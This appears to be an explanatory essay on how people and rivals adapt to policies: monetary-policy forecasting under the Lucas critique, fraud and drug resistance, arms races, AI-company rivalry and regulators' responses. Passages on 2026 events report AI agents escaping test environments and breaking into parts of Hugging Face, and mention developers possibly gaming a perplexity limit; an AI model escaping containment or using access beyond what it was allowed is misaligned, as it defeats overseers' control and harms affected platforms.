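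McKay and Wolf include the anticipation by also using *news shocks*, which are announcements today about policy in later periods. Suppose that people care only about the interest rates they expect, not why they expect them. Then a new rule has the same effect as a set of departures from the old rule, all announced at the start, that lead people to expect the same interest rates. McKay and Wolf proved that, under their assumptions, an economist can calculate the effect of the new rule from the measured responses to such announcements, without knowing the equations that govern households and firms.

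For example, suppose an oil shock leaves inflation 3 points above normal this year, while the central bank raises interest rates by a point this year and, as everyone expects, by another point for next year only. What would inflation have been if it had left rates alone? Past data show that an unexpected one-year rise lowers inflation by 0.5 points that year, and that announcing such a rise a year ahead lowers inflation by 0.3 points in the year of the announcement. Without any rises, inflation this year would have been 3.8 points above normal. Someone who used only the unexpected rises would say 3.5, because they would miss the effect of people expecting next year's rise. (These figures are invented.)

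The method still assumes that responses are proportional to the size of the policy change and the same in a boom as in a slump. It also assumes that people understand the new rule from the start, and that the rule affects households and firms only through the path of policy they expect. McKay and Wolf say the method suits comparisons between ways of responding to shocks, but not changes in the inflation target, so it couldn't handle the move from 2% to 6% in the invented Phillips curve. Nor does it cover economies in which people use policy to infer things they can't see. Lucas's sellers seem to fall outside it for a related reason, because how they interpret a price depends on how erratic policy has been.

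In principle, the method needs evidence on announcements at every horizon. McKay and Wolf used two kinds of surprise, one brief and one more gradual, and looked for the combination that best matched each new rule. The match was close for most of the rules they tried, but not for a fixed interest rate. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, objected that with news shocks there are more shocks than observed variables, so economists can't recover the necessary responses from the data. McKay and Wolf assume outside evidence that isolates each shock, so the objection seems strongest where no such evidence exists.

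Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that most available evidence concerns short-lived changes in interest rates. They therefore used measured responses where they could and models only to extend those responses to more lasting changes. For one question, how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero, they got much the same answer from the data alone as from the data and models together.

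In standard models, the central bank could have immediately lowered the inflation that began in 2021 by guiding expectations of future interest rates, with little or no short-run loss of output. The same strategy was ineffective in models where firms that set prices give less weight to the distant future. Both kinds of model matched the evidence on short-lived changes, so that evidence couldn't be used to tell which was right. Whether a model distinguished between different kinds of household made little difference.

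This work answers the Lucas critique for a limited class of policies. Where the assumptions hold and the evidence exists, the measured responses already reflect people's expectations. For lasting changes, economists still need a theory of how people form expectations about the distant future. They disagree about that theory, and forecasts depend on it more at longer horizons.

### What carries over to other forecasters

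Lucas's problem can arise for any agent that learns from data about other people, if their decisions depend on what they expect the agent to do. Suppose an online shop's pricing system learns from past data that a surprise one-day discount doubles sales. If it then offers the discount every Friday, customers will start to wait for Fridays, and sales on other days will change too. Even if the system forecast daily sales accurately under the old prices, it may not be able to forecast the effect of the new ones. Frequent retraining helps in the same way as yearly correction of the Phillips curve. It corrects the forecasts after customers have begun to adapt, but each retrained version still treats their current habits as fixed.

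The critique alone doesn't show whether a forecast will be too high or too low. Expectations made the temporary tax credit several times more powerful than the standard forecast implied, but in the Phillips-curve example they cancelled the gain. A forecaster who knows only that people will adapt therefore can't correct for it by lowering every estimate.

Some of the argument is specific to macroeconomics. Central banks announce their policies, and millions of people have money at stake in them, so it is more reasonable to assume that people know a central bank's rule than that customers know a shop's pricing rule. Economists also have only one history to study, with few policy changes in it. A shop can try a new pricing rule in a few cities first, though the trial has to last long enough for customers there to adapt.

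No one in Lucas's examples is trying to defeat the policy either. Each household or firm is too small to affect the result, so it takes the policy as given and does the best it can for itself. Workers who ask for higher pay because they expect 6% inflation help push unemployment back up, but they gain nothing from the rise.

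## What happens when others gain by undoing an effect?

A spammer, unlike the workers in Lucas's examples, tries to defeat the other side and earns more each time the spam filter fails. The spammer's response is a *countermove*, an adaptive response by an agent that gains from undoing what another agent has achieved.

Suppose an online shop loses money to ten equally common kinds of card fraud and installs software that blocks nine of them completely. In the first week, its losses fall by 90%. Then the thieves find the kind that still works and switch to it, and losses return to nearly their old level. Honest customers might change their habits too, but they would have no reason to seek out the one kind of fraud the software misses. If the shop blocks that kind as well, the thieves will look for another. The first week's results are therefore a poor guide to next year's losses, which depend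 more on the software's weakest point and how long thieves take to find it.

Competitors can also wipe out a gain without wishing anybody harm. If a baker does well with a new kind of loaf, other bakers will copy it until it earns little more than ordinary bread. They only want the same profit, so they stop once the extra profit is no longer worth the effort of copying, whereas thieves carry on as long as there is something worth stealing.

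### Copying in the stock market

Finance researchers have identified many company traits that seemed to predict which shares would do well, such as small size or a recent rise in share price. An investor can try to profit by buying the shares predicted to do well and betting against those predicted to do badly. But other investors read the same research, and as they buy the underpriced shares, the prices rise and the opportunity shrinks.

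In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) measured this for 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they built a portfolio that bought the most favoured fifth of shares and bet against the least favoured fifth. They compared the portfolio's returns in the years the original study covered, in the gap between the end of those data and publication (56 months on average), and in the years after publication.

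The gap between the end of the original data and publication helps to separate investors' reactions from luck. Researchers look at many traits and publish the ones that work, so some predictors will have looked good by chance. Those should fail as soon as the original data end, whereas most investors will react only after publication. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data, or about 7% a year. Its return was 26% lower than that during the gap and 58% lower after publication, when it earned about 3% a year. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-percentage-point difference to investors who learned from the publications. They treat this as a minimum, because some traders probably knew of the findings earlier and reacted during the gap.

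Trading in the relevant shares rose after publication, and so did bets against the disfavoured ones, which suggests that investors were indeed using the research. Returns held up better where the shares were risky to hold or hard to trade, and copying was therefore more expensive. The reaction also took time. Returns in the first two years after publication were about as low as in the later part of the gap, and they fell further in the third and fourth years. (The fifth year was better again, but results for single years are less reliable.)

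Trading costs and other things also changed over the same decades. When McLean and Pontiff removed all changes common to the predictors in a given month, the fall after publication was still 53%. But luck may account for more of it than they estimated. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* examined how far each strategy's risk-adjusted return fell after the original data ended. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation, with later strategies losing more. That could mean investors were putting more money into new findings, or researchers were searching the data harder. The other important variables related to overfitting, or tailoring a strategy too closely to past data.

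### Drug resistance

A countermove doesn't require intent. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, and any that survive because of a mutation then multiply with less competition. *Antibiotic Resistance Threats in the United States* (CDC, 2019) adds that bacteria can pass resistance genes directly to others, including some that have never been exposed to the drug. A single bacterium doesn't plan or learn, but the population changes, and a different drug would have left different survivors. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the population together with natural selection looks more like an agent than any one bacterium does, much as their thermostat counted as an agent only together with its designers.

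The table gives dates from two reviews, *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia* and *Phytochemicals as Antimicrobials*, which differ on tetracyclines.

| Drug | Discovered or introduced | Resistance reported | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptomycin | 1943 | 1946 | 3 |
| Tetracyclines | 1945 | 1948 or 1953 | 3 or 8 |
| Chloramphenicol | 1947 | 1950 | 3 |
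| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988 | 30 |
| Methicillin | 1959 | 1961 | 2 |

Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, tried to trace widely cited dates such as these for antibiotics back to the original reports and could not verify many of them. The dates seemed to show resistance appearing sooner for newer drugs, but they concluded that the available antibiotic data could not support this. They could trace most of the dates for antifungal drugs, and those did show the trend. Resistance may now be evolving faster, perhaps because new drugs resemble old ones that microbes already resist. Alternatively, doctors may only be detecting it sooner because they look harder for it.

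The lag also depends on whether one counts to the first appearance of resistance or to the point where it is common. Penicillin resistance appeared about four years after doctors began using the drug, according to *Advancements in alternative approaches*. Two years later, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant (Kennedy and Read, 2017, *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*). Penicillin would usually still have helped a patient when resistance first appeared, but might well not have two years later.

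Bacteria can then evolve resistance to new drugs too. The CDC says some gut bacteria developed enzymes that destroy penicillins and many of the broader drugs that followed. Doctors turned to carbapenems, the newest and broadest drugs in the same family, and some of these bacteria now make enzymes that destroy carbapenems too. Daptomycin's developers designed it with resistance in mind, but Witzany and colleagues note that doctors recorded resistance two years after its introduction.

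Vaccines put pressure on microbes too, yet most human vaccines have kept working for decades. Kennedy and Read give two reasons. Vaccines act early, before the microbes have multiplied, and they train the body to attack many parts of a microbe at once, whereas a drug usually attacks one. The arithmetic is strongly in favour of both. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million happens to resist a given drug. An infection of 10 billion bacteria would then contain about 100 resistant ones. If treatment began when there were only 10,000 bacteria, the chance of finding even one would be about 1 in 10,000. And if a patient took two drugs that required unrelated mutations, the chance that any of the 10 billion resisted both would be about one in a million. (These figures are invented.)

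The exceptions support this explanation. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept the birds healthy but let the virus multiply in them and spread, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. In farmed fish, a single mutation let a bacterium evade a vaccine. So even an opponent that multiplies by the billion isn't guaranteed to find a successful countermove, however long it has. An action can last if it gives the opponent few chances to vary and has no single weak point.

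### Parasites from the past and the future

If two opponents adapt to each other at the same speed, neither may appear to gain an advantage. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A *time-shift experiment* can reveal the adaptation by testing one side against opponents from earlier, the same and later times.

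Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, studied water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* and a bacterium that infects them. Both leave dormant forms in the mud at the bottom of ponds, where new layers settle on top of old ones. The researchers took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond, with layers up to 39 years old, and cut them into slices that each covered about two to four years. They hatched fleas from each slice and exposed them to bacteria from the same slice and from the slices just below and above it.

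On average, bacteria from the fleas' own time infected 65% of the fleas, compared with 55% for earlier bacteria and 57% for later bacteria. Contemporary bacteria did better than earlier ones in 10 of the 13 comparisons and better than later ones in 11. So the bacteria had adapted to the fleas around them within a few years, and lost that fit as the fleas changed. Yet the infection rate among fleas and bacteria from the same time showed no trend over the whole period, so someone tracking only that rate might have concluded that neither side was adapting.

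The effect was clear only in the core from which the researchers had taken three samples of bacteria per layer. In the core with one sample per layer, results varied so much between layers that no overall pattern was significant. An earlier study of one year at another site had found no evidence of such adaptation. *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2019) describes a later experiment with worms and bacteria that found the same pattern. Worms were less fit when infected by bacteria from their own time than when infected by bacteria from earlier or later.

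Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, contrast this with experiments on bacteria and the viruses that attack them. Viruses from later in the experiments infected bacteria better than contemporary viruses did, and earlier viruses did worse. Each side was accumulating improvements, so old defences no longer worked well. In the pond, the types that did well seem to have kept changing without either side improving overall, and a defence that had stopped working could become useful again.

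People's immune systems can lose old defences too. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient who had carried hepatitis C since 1977. In 1990, the patient's antibodies could not neutralise either the 1977 strain or the 1990 strain. A year later they could neutralise the 1990 strain, but still not the 1977 one.

A countermove can also come too late to work. In a simple model from Gandon and colleagues, there are two types of host, and each of two types of parasite can infect only one of them. Suppose the share of each type swings between 20% and 80% over an eight-year cycle. If the parasites' cycle runs one year behind the hosts', on average they can infect 56% of the hosts they meet. If it runs three years behind, they can infect only 44%, fewer than if the mix of parasites never changed, because most of them are adapted to hosts that have become rare. Anyone facing such an opponent gains by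 changing before it can catch up.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described how two countries build up weapons in response to each other. If *x* and *y* are their levels of arms, Richardson's equations are

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*.

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms grow. The rates *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms *g* and *h* are each country's grievances against the other, which can be negative if it feels goodwill.

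Suppose country X adds one unit of arms. Country Y will eventually add *l/b* units in reply, and X will then add another *kl/ab* units. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, each round is smaller than the one before, and the race settles with X holding (*bg + kh*)/(*ab − kl*) units and Y holding (*ah + lg*)/(*ab − kl*). If *kl* is greater, each round is larger and both countries' arms keep growing.

With *k* = *l* = 1, *a* = *b* = 2 and a grievance of 1 on each side, this gives 3/3, or one unit each. With *a* = *b* = 0.9, the race never settles, because *kl* is 1 and *ab* is 0.81. The table shows each country's arms in these two cases and one in between, if both start with none.

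| *a* and *b* | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 17.2 | 63.9 | no limit |

After one year, the arms race that will settle at 10 looks almost the same as the one that will never settle. After 20 years, the second has more than seven times as many arms as the first. A small error in estimating how strongly a rival reacts may therefore have little effect on a short forecast but make a long one badly wrong.

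As long as grievance is positive, it affects the level of arms but not whether the race settles. When grievance is negative, meaning goodwill, the outcome can depend on where the countries start. With *a* = *b* = 0.9 and both grievances at −1, the countries will disarm completely if each starts with fewer than 10 units of arms, and will race without limit if each starts with more.

The equations also show how much a rival's reaction reduces an advantage. In the race that settled at one unit each, if X's grievance rose from 1 to 2 and Y did nothing, X would build up to 1.5 units and lead by 0.5. Because Y reacts, X ends up with 1.67 units and Y with 1.33, so X builds more than it planned and gets two-thirds of that lead.

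### The security dilemma

Richardson's countries can arm even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the *security dilemma*, in the 1970s. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, tanks bought to defend a border can also be used to invade a neighbour. Other states respond, and the first state may end up no safer than before.

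Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the available weapons. If defending is easier than attacking, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours much. If others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state that wants only safety can show this by what it buys. The dilemma is worst where attack has the advantage and the same weapons serve both purposes.

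Jervis also contrasted two models of how an opponent reacts to threats and concessions. In the *spiral model*, both sides mainly want security, so threats frighten the other side into arming and concessions can calm it. In the *deterrence model*, the other side wants to expand and is looking for signs of weakness, so firmness restrains it and concessions lead it to demand more. A policy that suits one kind of opponent can be disastrous against the other, and a government often can't be sure which kind it faces.

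In Richardson's equations, one can represent this as a change of sign. With *l* = 1, Y arms when X does. With *l* = −1, Y backs down. Keep the other rates at *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 2. When X's grievance rises from 1 to 2, the first kind of opponent goes from 1 unit of arms to 1.33, while the second goes from 0.2 to none. A forecaster who knows that Y will react strongly, but not in which direction, can't tell whether X's build-up will make Y stronger or weaker. (Richardson recognised this, and later added a term for submission because countries also arm to overawe their enemies.)

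Tests of Richardson's model have been less successful than its mathematics. His best-known example used the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increases rose almost exactly in line with the total, as the model predicted. But there were only four increases, and many other self-reinforcing processes would produce the same pattern.

Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson did not specify what the variables in the arms-race equations refer to, which could be budgets, stocks of weapons or hostile acts. This let researchers apply the model to many situations, but nobody can test it without first choosing an interpretation, so a failed test may reflect a poor choice of interpretation rather than a flaw in the model. Researchers got discouraging results when they applied the model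 to news data on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and when they simulated a version with three parties.

Richardson's equations also assume that countries react automatically, at fixed rates, without anticipating what the other side will do next. A government that expected a runaway race might seek a treaty, or attack before it fell behind. Either response would change *k* and *l*, which is Lucas's objection again. Richardson called the treatment a caricature. It seems much more useful for showing how strong reactions can turn into a runaway race than for forecasting a particular one.

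### Rivalry between AI developers

Companies that build AI copy each other and also have opposed interests. When one company releases a better model, others try to match it. The model still works as well as before, but the company's lead shrinks. This may not matter to a company that only wants a useful product, but a company that plans to be ahead in two years has to forecast what its rivals will build in that time, and they have to forecast what it will build. How much a company loses by delaying a model for safety tests also depends on what its rivals do during the delay.

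OpenAI, a leading developer, openly confronted this problem in 2026. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported its appeals that September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, and noted that agreement might be hard to reach. Demand for OpenAI's newest model was then so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

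On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put that idea forward a week earlier.

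OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The company said its pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". The argument depends on how rivals react. If rivals slowed down whenever one company did, a pause would put that company at little disadvantage and no agreement would be needed. If rivals carry on, or speed up because they see a chance to take the lead, each company has a reason to race even if all of them would prefer to go slower.

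Whether an agreement would hold depends largely on how quickly the others would notice a breach. Suppose two companies each gain 3 a month while both respect a limit and 1 a month while both race. A company that secretly breaks the limit gains 4 a month until the other finds out and starts racing too. Over 24 months, a company gains 72 if both respect the limit. If it cheats and escapes notice for 6 months, it gains 24 in that time and 18 afterwards, or 42 in total. It gains more by cheating only if the breach stays hidden for more than 16 months. But if both companies expect the contest to end in 6 months, it gains more by cheating if the breach stays hidden for more than 4.

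In this example, a longer horizon helps the companies cooperate because each has more time to punish a breach by the other. But if a breach takes 4 months to discover, each company will want to cheat when fewer than 6 months remain. The other can foresee that and may cheat first, so the agreement could unravel. An agreement is therefore more fragile if companies believe that whoever reaches some level of AI first will win for good.

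The proposal leaves open the details that matter most in this calculation. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Perplexity would make checking easier if companies reported it honestly, but limiting one score would also encourage them to improve in ways it doesn't measure.

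OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, so companies that agree to slow down may still face a government that wants them to speed up, or a foreign rival outside the agreement. AI also seems close to Jervis's worst case in at least one respect, because other countries can't easily tell whether a country intends to use it for defense or attack. A system that can find flaws in software helps a country to repair its own networks and to break into someone else's. Slowing down might reassure other countries or persuade them that they can win, depending on which of Jervis's two models describes them better.

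## How do regulators react, and how do the regulated react to them?

Regulators usually react more slowly than rivals because they have to follow procedures that can take years. When they act, the firms and people they regulate respond, and those responses can undo much of the intended effect.

### What sets regulators off, and how long they take

Visible harm is the most obvious trigger for regulatory action. In autumn 1937, an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans. By the following June, the US had a law requiring drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Complaints can also lead regulators to open a case, and press coverage can lead politicians to demand one.

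Sometimes a product faces new rules simply because it has grown. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If an app has 5 million users there and grows by 10% a month, it will pass that threshold after about 23 months. Someone judging the app over three years therefore has to consider duties that they could ignore over one month. A small trial won't reveal this kind of reaction, because it happens only once the product is large.

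The table shows how long each stage took in some well-known cases. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC is the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity to inquiry | Reports about Cambridge Analytica, March 2018, to the FTC confirming an investigation of Facebook | 9 days |
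| Inquiry to penalty under existing law | Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC, July 2019 | 16 months |
| Scandal to new law | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001, to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts, July 2002 | 8 months |
| Proposal to new law | EU data protection regulation, January 2012 to April 2016 | 4 years 3 months |
| New law to taking effect | The same regulation, May 2018 | 2 years 1 month |
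| Taking effect to first large fine | France's €50 million fine on Google, January 2019 | 8 months |

Writing new rules is usually the slow part of a regulator's response, though a big enough scandal can speed it up. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average, and as many as 19, to issue a standard. An agency that already has the power it needs can act much sooner.

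A goal can start out purely commercial and become political later. A company with a new payment app needs customers and working software in its first month. Within a year or so, it may need a regulator to close an inquiry in its favour. Over three years, a legislature may change the licence the company needs, and an election may change who sits in the legislature.

### Facebook's Libra

Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra on 18 June 2019. A reserve of bank deposits and government debt in several currencies would back it, and Facebook's more than two billion users would be able to send it to each other by phone. An association with 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, planned to launch it in the first half of 2020.

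The same day, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said Libra must not become a sovereign currency, and Maxine Waters, chair of the US House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to stop work on it. In July the Federal Reserve chairman, Jerome Powell, told Congress that Libra raised serious concerns about privacy, money laundering and financial stability. In September Le Maire said France could not authorise its development in Europe.

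PayPal left the association on 4 October. On 8 October two US senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that regulators would look closely at all their payment business if they went ahead. All three left on 11 October. Later that month Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the company would not take part in a launch anywhere in the world until US regulators approved.

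The association then tried to change the product to suit its critics. In April 2020 it added coins tied to single currencies and dropped a plan to let anyone help run the network. It renamed the project Diem that December. In May 2021 it gave up its application for a Swiss licence and arranged for Silvergate, a Californian bank, to issue a dollar coin instead. On 31 January 2022 Diem announced it was selling its assets to Silvergate for about $182 million. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

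Libra was stopped without a new law. The EU's law on such currencies came in 2023 and the first dedicated US law in 2025, six years after Libra was announced. Officials could act earlier because they already supervised the banks and payment companies that Libra needed. The most damaging early reaction came from those companies, which left the project because of what they expected regulators to do.

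Regulators were especially wary of Facebook because it was settling the Cambridge Analytica case at the time. Smaller issuers of similar coins met less resistance, and by October 2021 people held about $127 billion of those coins. This suggests that officials objected more to Facebook's size and reputation than to the technology. A forecast based only on demand for cheap payments would have missed this reaction.

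### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Libra's backers changed their product to win approval. But firms often look for a way to keep doing what a rule was supposed to prevent. The economist Edward Kane, writing mainly about banks in the 1970s and 1980s, called the resulting cycle the *regulatory dialectic*. A regulator imposes a rule that costs firms money, the firms find a way round it, and the regulator responds with a new rule, which the firms also try to avoid. Kane expected firms to find ways round rules faster than regulators made new ones.

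The US cap on the interest that banks could pay on deposits was one of Kane's main examples. It dated from 1933 and mattered little while market interest rates were low. By 1981 short-term government debt paid about 14%, while an ordinary savings account could pay little more than 5%. The cap didn't apply to money market funds, which first appeared in 1971, so they could offer savers close to the market rate. The funds' assets grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $180 billion in 1981. Congress largely retreated from the cap, voting in 1980 to phase it out and in 1982 letting banks offer an account that competed with the funds.

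The cap caused much more avoidance once avoiding it was worth more. A forecaster who looked only at its first thirty years would have thought it easy to enforce.

How much of the time rules work also depends on how quickly each side reacts. Suppose firms need 6 months to find a way round each rule, and the regulator then needs 30 months to close the loophole. The rules would work for only a sixth of the time, although they would look fully effective in an evaluation after 3 months. If the regulator halved its lag to 15 months, they would work for 29% of the time.

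### How much of a rule's effect do people offset?

People can also offset a rule's benefit while obeying it. In the 1960s the US began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that these studies ignored the safety features people would have bought anyway, and the tendency of drivers to take more risks in safer cars. He estimated that these two effects cancelled nearly all of the benefit. In his data over time, the features seemed to save some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died.

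Later tests have not generally found such a large offset. In a 2003 study of US seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. In 2007, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit did find a clear reaction among NASCAR drivers, who drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Racing drivers have much more to gain from taking risks than commuters do, which may explain the difference.

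The offset was much larger when Purdue Pharma changed its opioid painkiller OxyContin. People who misused the drug often crushed the pills to snort or inject them. In August 2010, Purdue replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. The change had the same purpose as a rule against misuse, though it was the company's decision rather than a regulator's.

William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found in 2019 that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the new OxyContin pill came out. They estimated that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one more heroin death. In a 2018 study, Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that states where more people had misused OxyContin saw a larger fall in its misuse after 2010 and a larger rise in heroin deaths. They attributed up to 80% of the threefold rise in US heroin deaths to the new pill. Their method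 assumes that, without it, heroin deaths would have followed similar paths in states with more and less misuse.

In 2021 Powell and Pacula found that the more affected states later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine too, and that the overall overdose rate had risen. They argued that new customers had helped the illegal market grow. The change looked like a success judged by OxyContin misuse, and about neutral judged by all opioid deaths over the first few years, but over a decade it appears to have caused more deaths.

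These cases suggest that people offset a rule most when they badly want what it takes away and have a close substitute. Seat-belt laws took little away from most drivers. People addicted to OxyContin badly needed opioids, and heroin was a cheap substitute.

### A model of banks, launderers and delay

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models both how banks react to a rule they must help enforce and how money launderers react to the enforcement. Each bank sees only part of a laundering network, so banks could catch more launderers by pooling what they know. But each bank has a reason to understate its suspicions, because honest reports bring investigations, reveal information to competitors and annoy customers whose payments the bank delays. Meanwhile, launderers watch which accounts the authorities freeze, then split their payments, make fewer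 of them or reroute them.

Ni and colleagues propose giving banks credit, such as lower penalties, for accurate reports. Once the truth about a transfer is known, a bank scores 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the probability of crime it reported and *y* is 1 if the transfer was criminal and 0 if not. A bank that believes the probability is 70% expects to score 0.79 if it reports 70%, but only 0.77 if it reports 56%. Early warnings also earn more. Credit grows by the value of the transfer times *γ* for each period between the warning and its confirmation. *γ* is below 1, and setting it close to 1 preserves most of the reward for warning early.

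A report made three periods before confirmation keeps 73% of its credit if *γ* is 0.9, but about 13% if *γ* is 0.5. A bank receives credit for every period in which it reported.

Honest reporting is each bank's best choice only under certain assumptions. The truth about a transfer must come out regardless of what the bank reported. Investigations must be based on the banks' pooled reports, and no bank may dominate the pool, so that a bank gains almost nothing by understating its suspicions. The credit must outweigh the costs of complying and revealing information. The authorities must score innocent transfers as well as criminal ones, because a bank that earned credit only for confirmed crimes would do best to report every transfer as certainly criminal.

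Launderers in the model respond to a freeze after a delay of *δ* periods. Ni and colleagues prove that over *T* periods their adaptation adds at most a loss of order *δT*(1 − *γ*)². Raising *γ* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this bound 25 times smaller, but for any fixed *γ* the bound still grows in proportion to *T*. It also rises with the delay, so it can't show that slower launderers are easier to catch.

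In a simulation with 1.4 million artificial transactions, launderers facing a fixed threshold for freezing accounts split their payments by a factor of 2.3 and made 35% fewer of them. The detection score fell by about 14%. With the credit scheme and *γ* at 0.9, launderers rarely gained by adapting, and the score fell by only 1.2%.

Ni and colleagues' proof that sharing can be worse than no sharing applies to voluntary sharing without rewards, despite the paper's title. The proof relies heavily on the assumptions that intense competition makes banks' reports almost worthless and that detection based on such reports is worse than what each bank could do alone. Milder understatement did less harm in simulations. When banks scaled down what they shared by a fifth, the system missed 20% of criminal transfers, compared with 22% when they shared nothing and 10% when they were honest.

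Compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible welfare in their simulations, compared with 54% for no sharing and 87% for the credit scheme. But in the model, banks under a mandate report everything they know. Real banks might comply only in form, as Ni and colleagues warn, so the 56% may be too high.

### The FTC and the AI companies

US regulators reacted to AI companies in 2026 without waiting for a new law. The FTC opened an investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and confirmed it publicly on 30 September. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation was already under way by then, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, so the disclosure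 did not trigger it.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC relied on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

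Such demands are an early stage, since they gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, but they already make a developer's plans depend on people who neither build nor buy its models. Asking for regulation may not help the companies. Walker reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. A company that asks for rules therefore has to consider what regulators will think it stands to gain.

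### A reaction to a rule not yet made

Developers are already predicting how they would respond to the limit on perplexity that OpenAI's leaders support. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's version, which ties the limit to progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures the first stage of training, *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the second stage, reinforcement learning, which improves skills such as writing code.

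Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out. One is that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149), so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Another is that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable.

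The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also expects companies to use the time to find better training methods.

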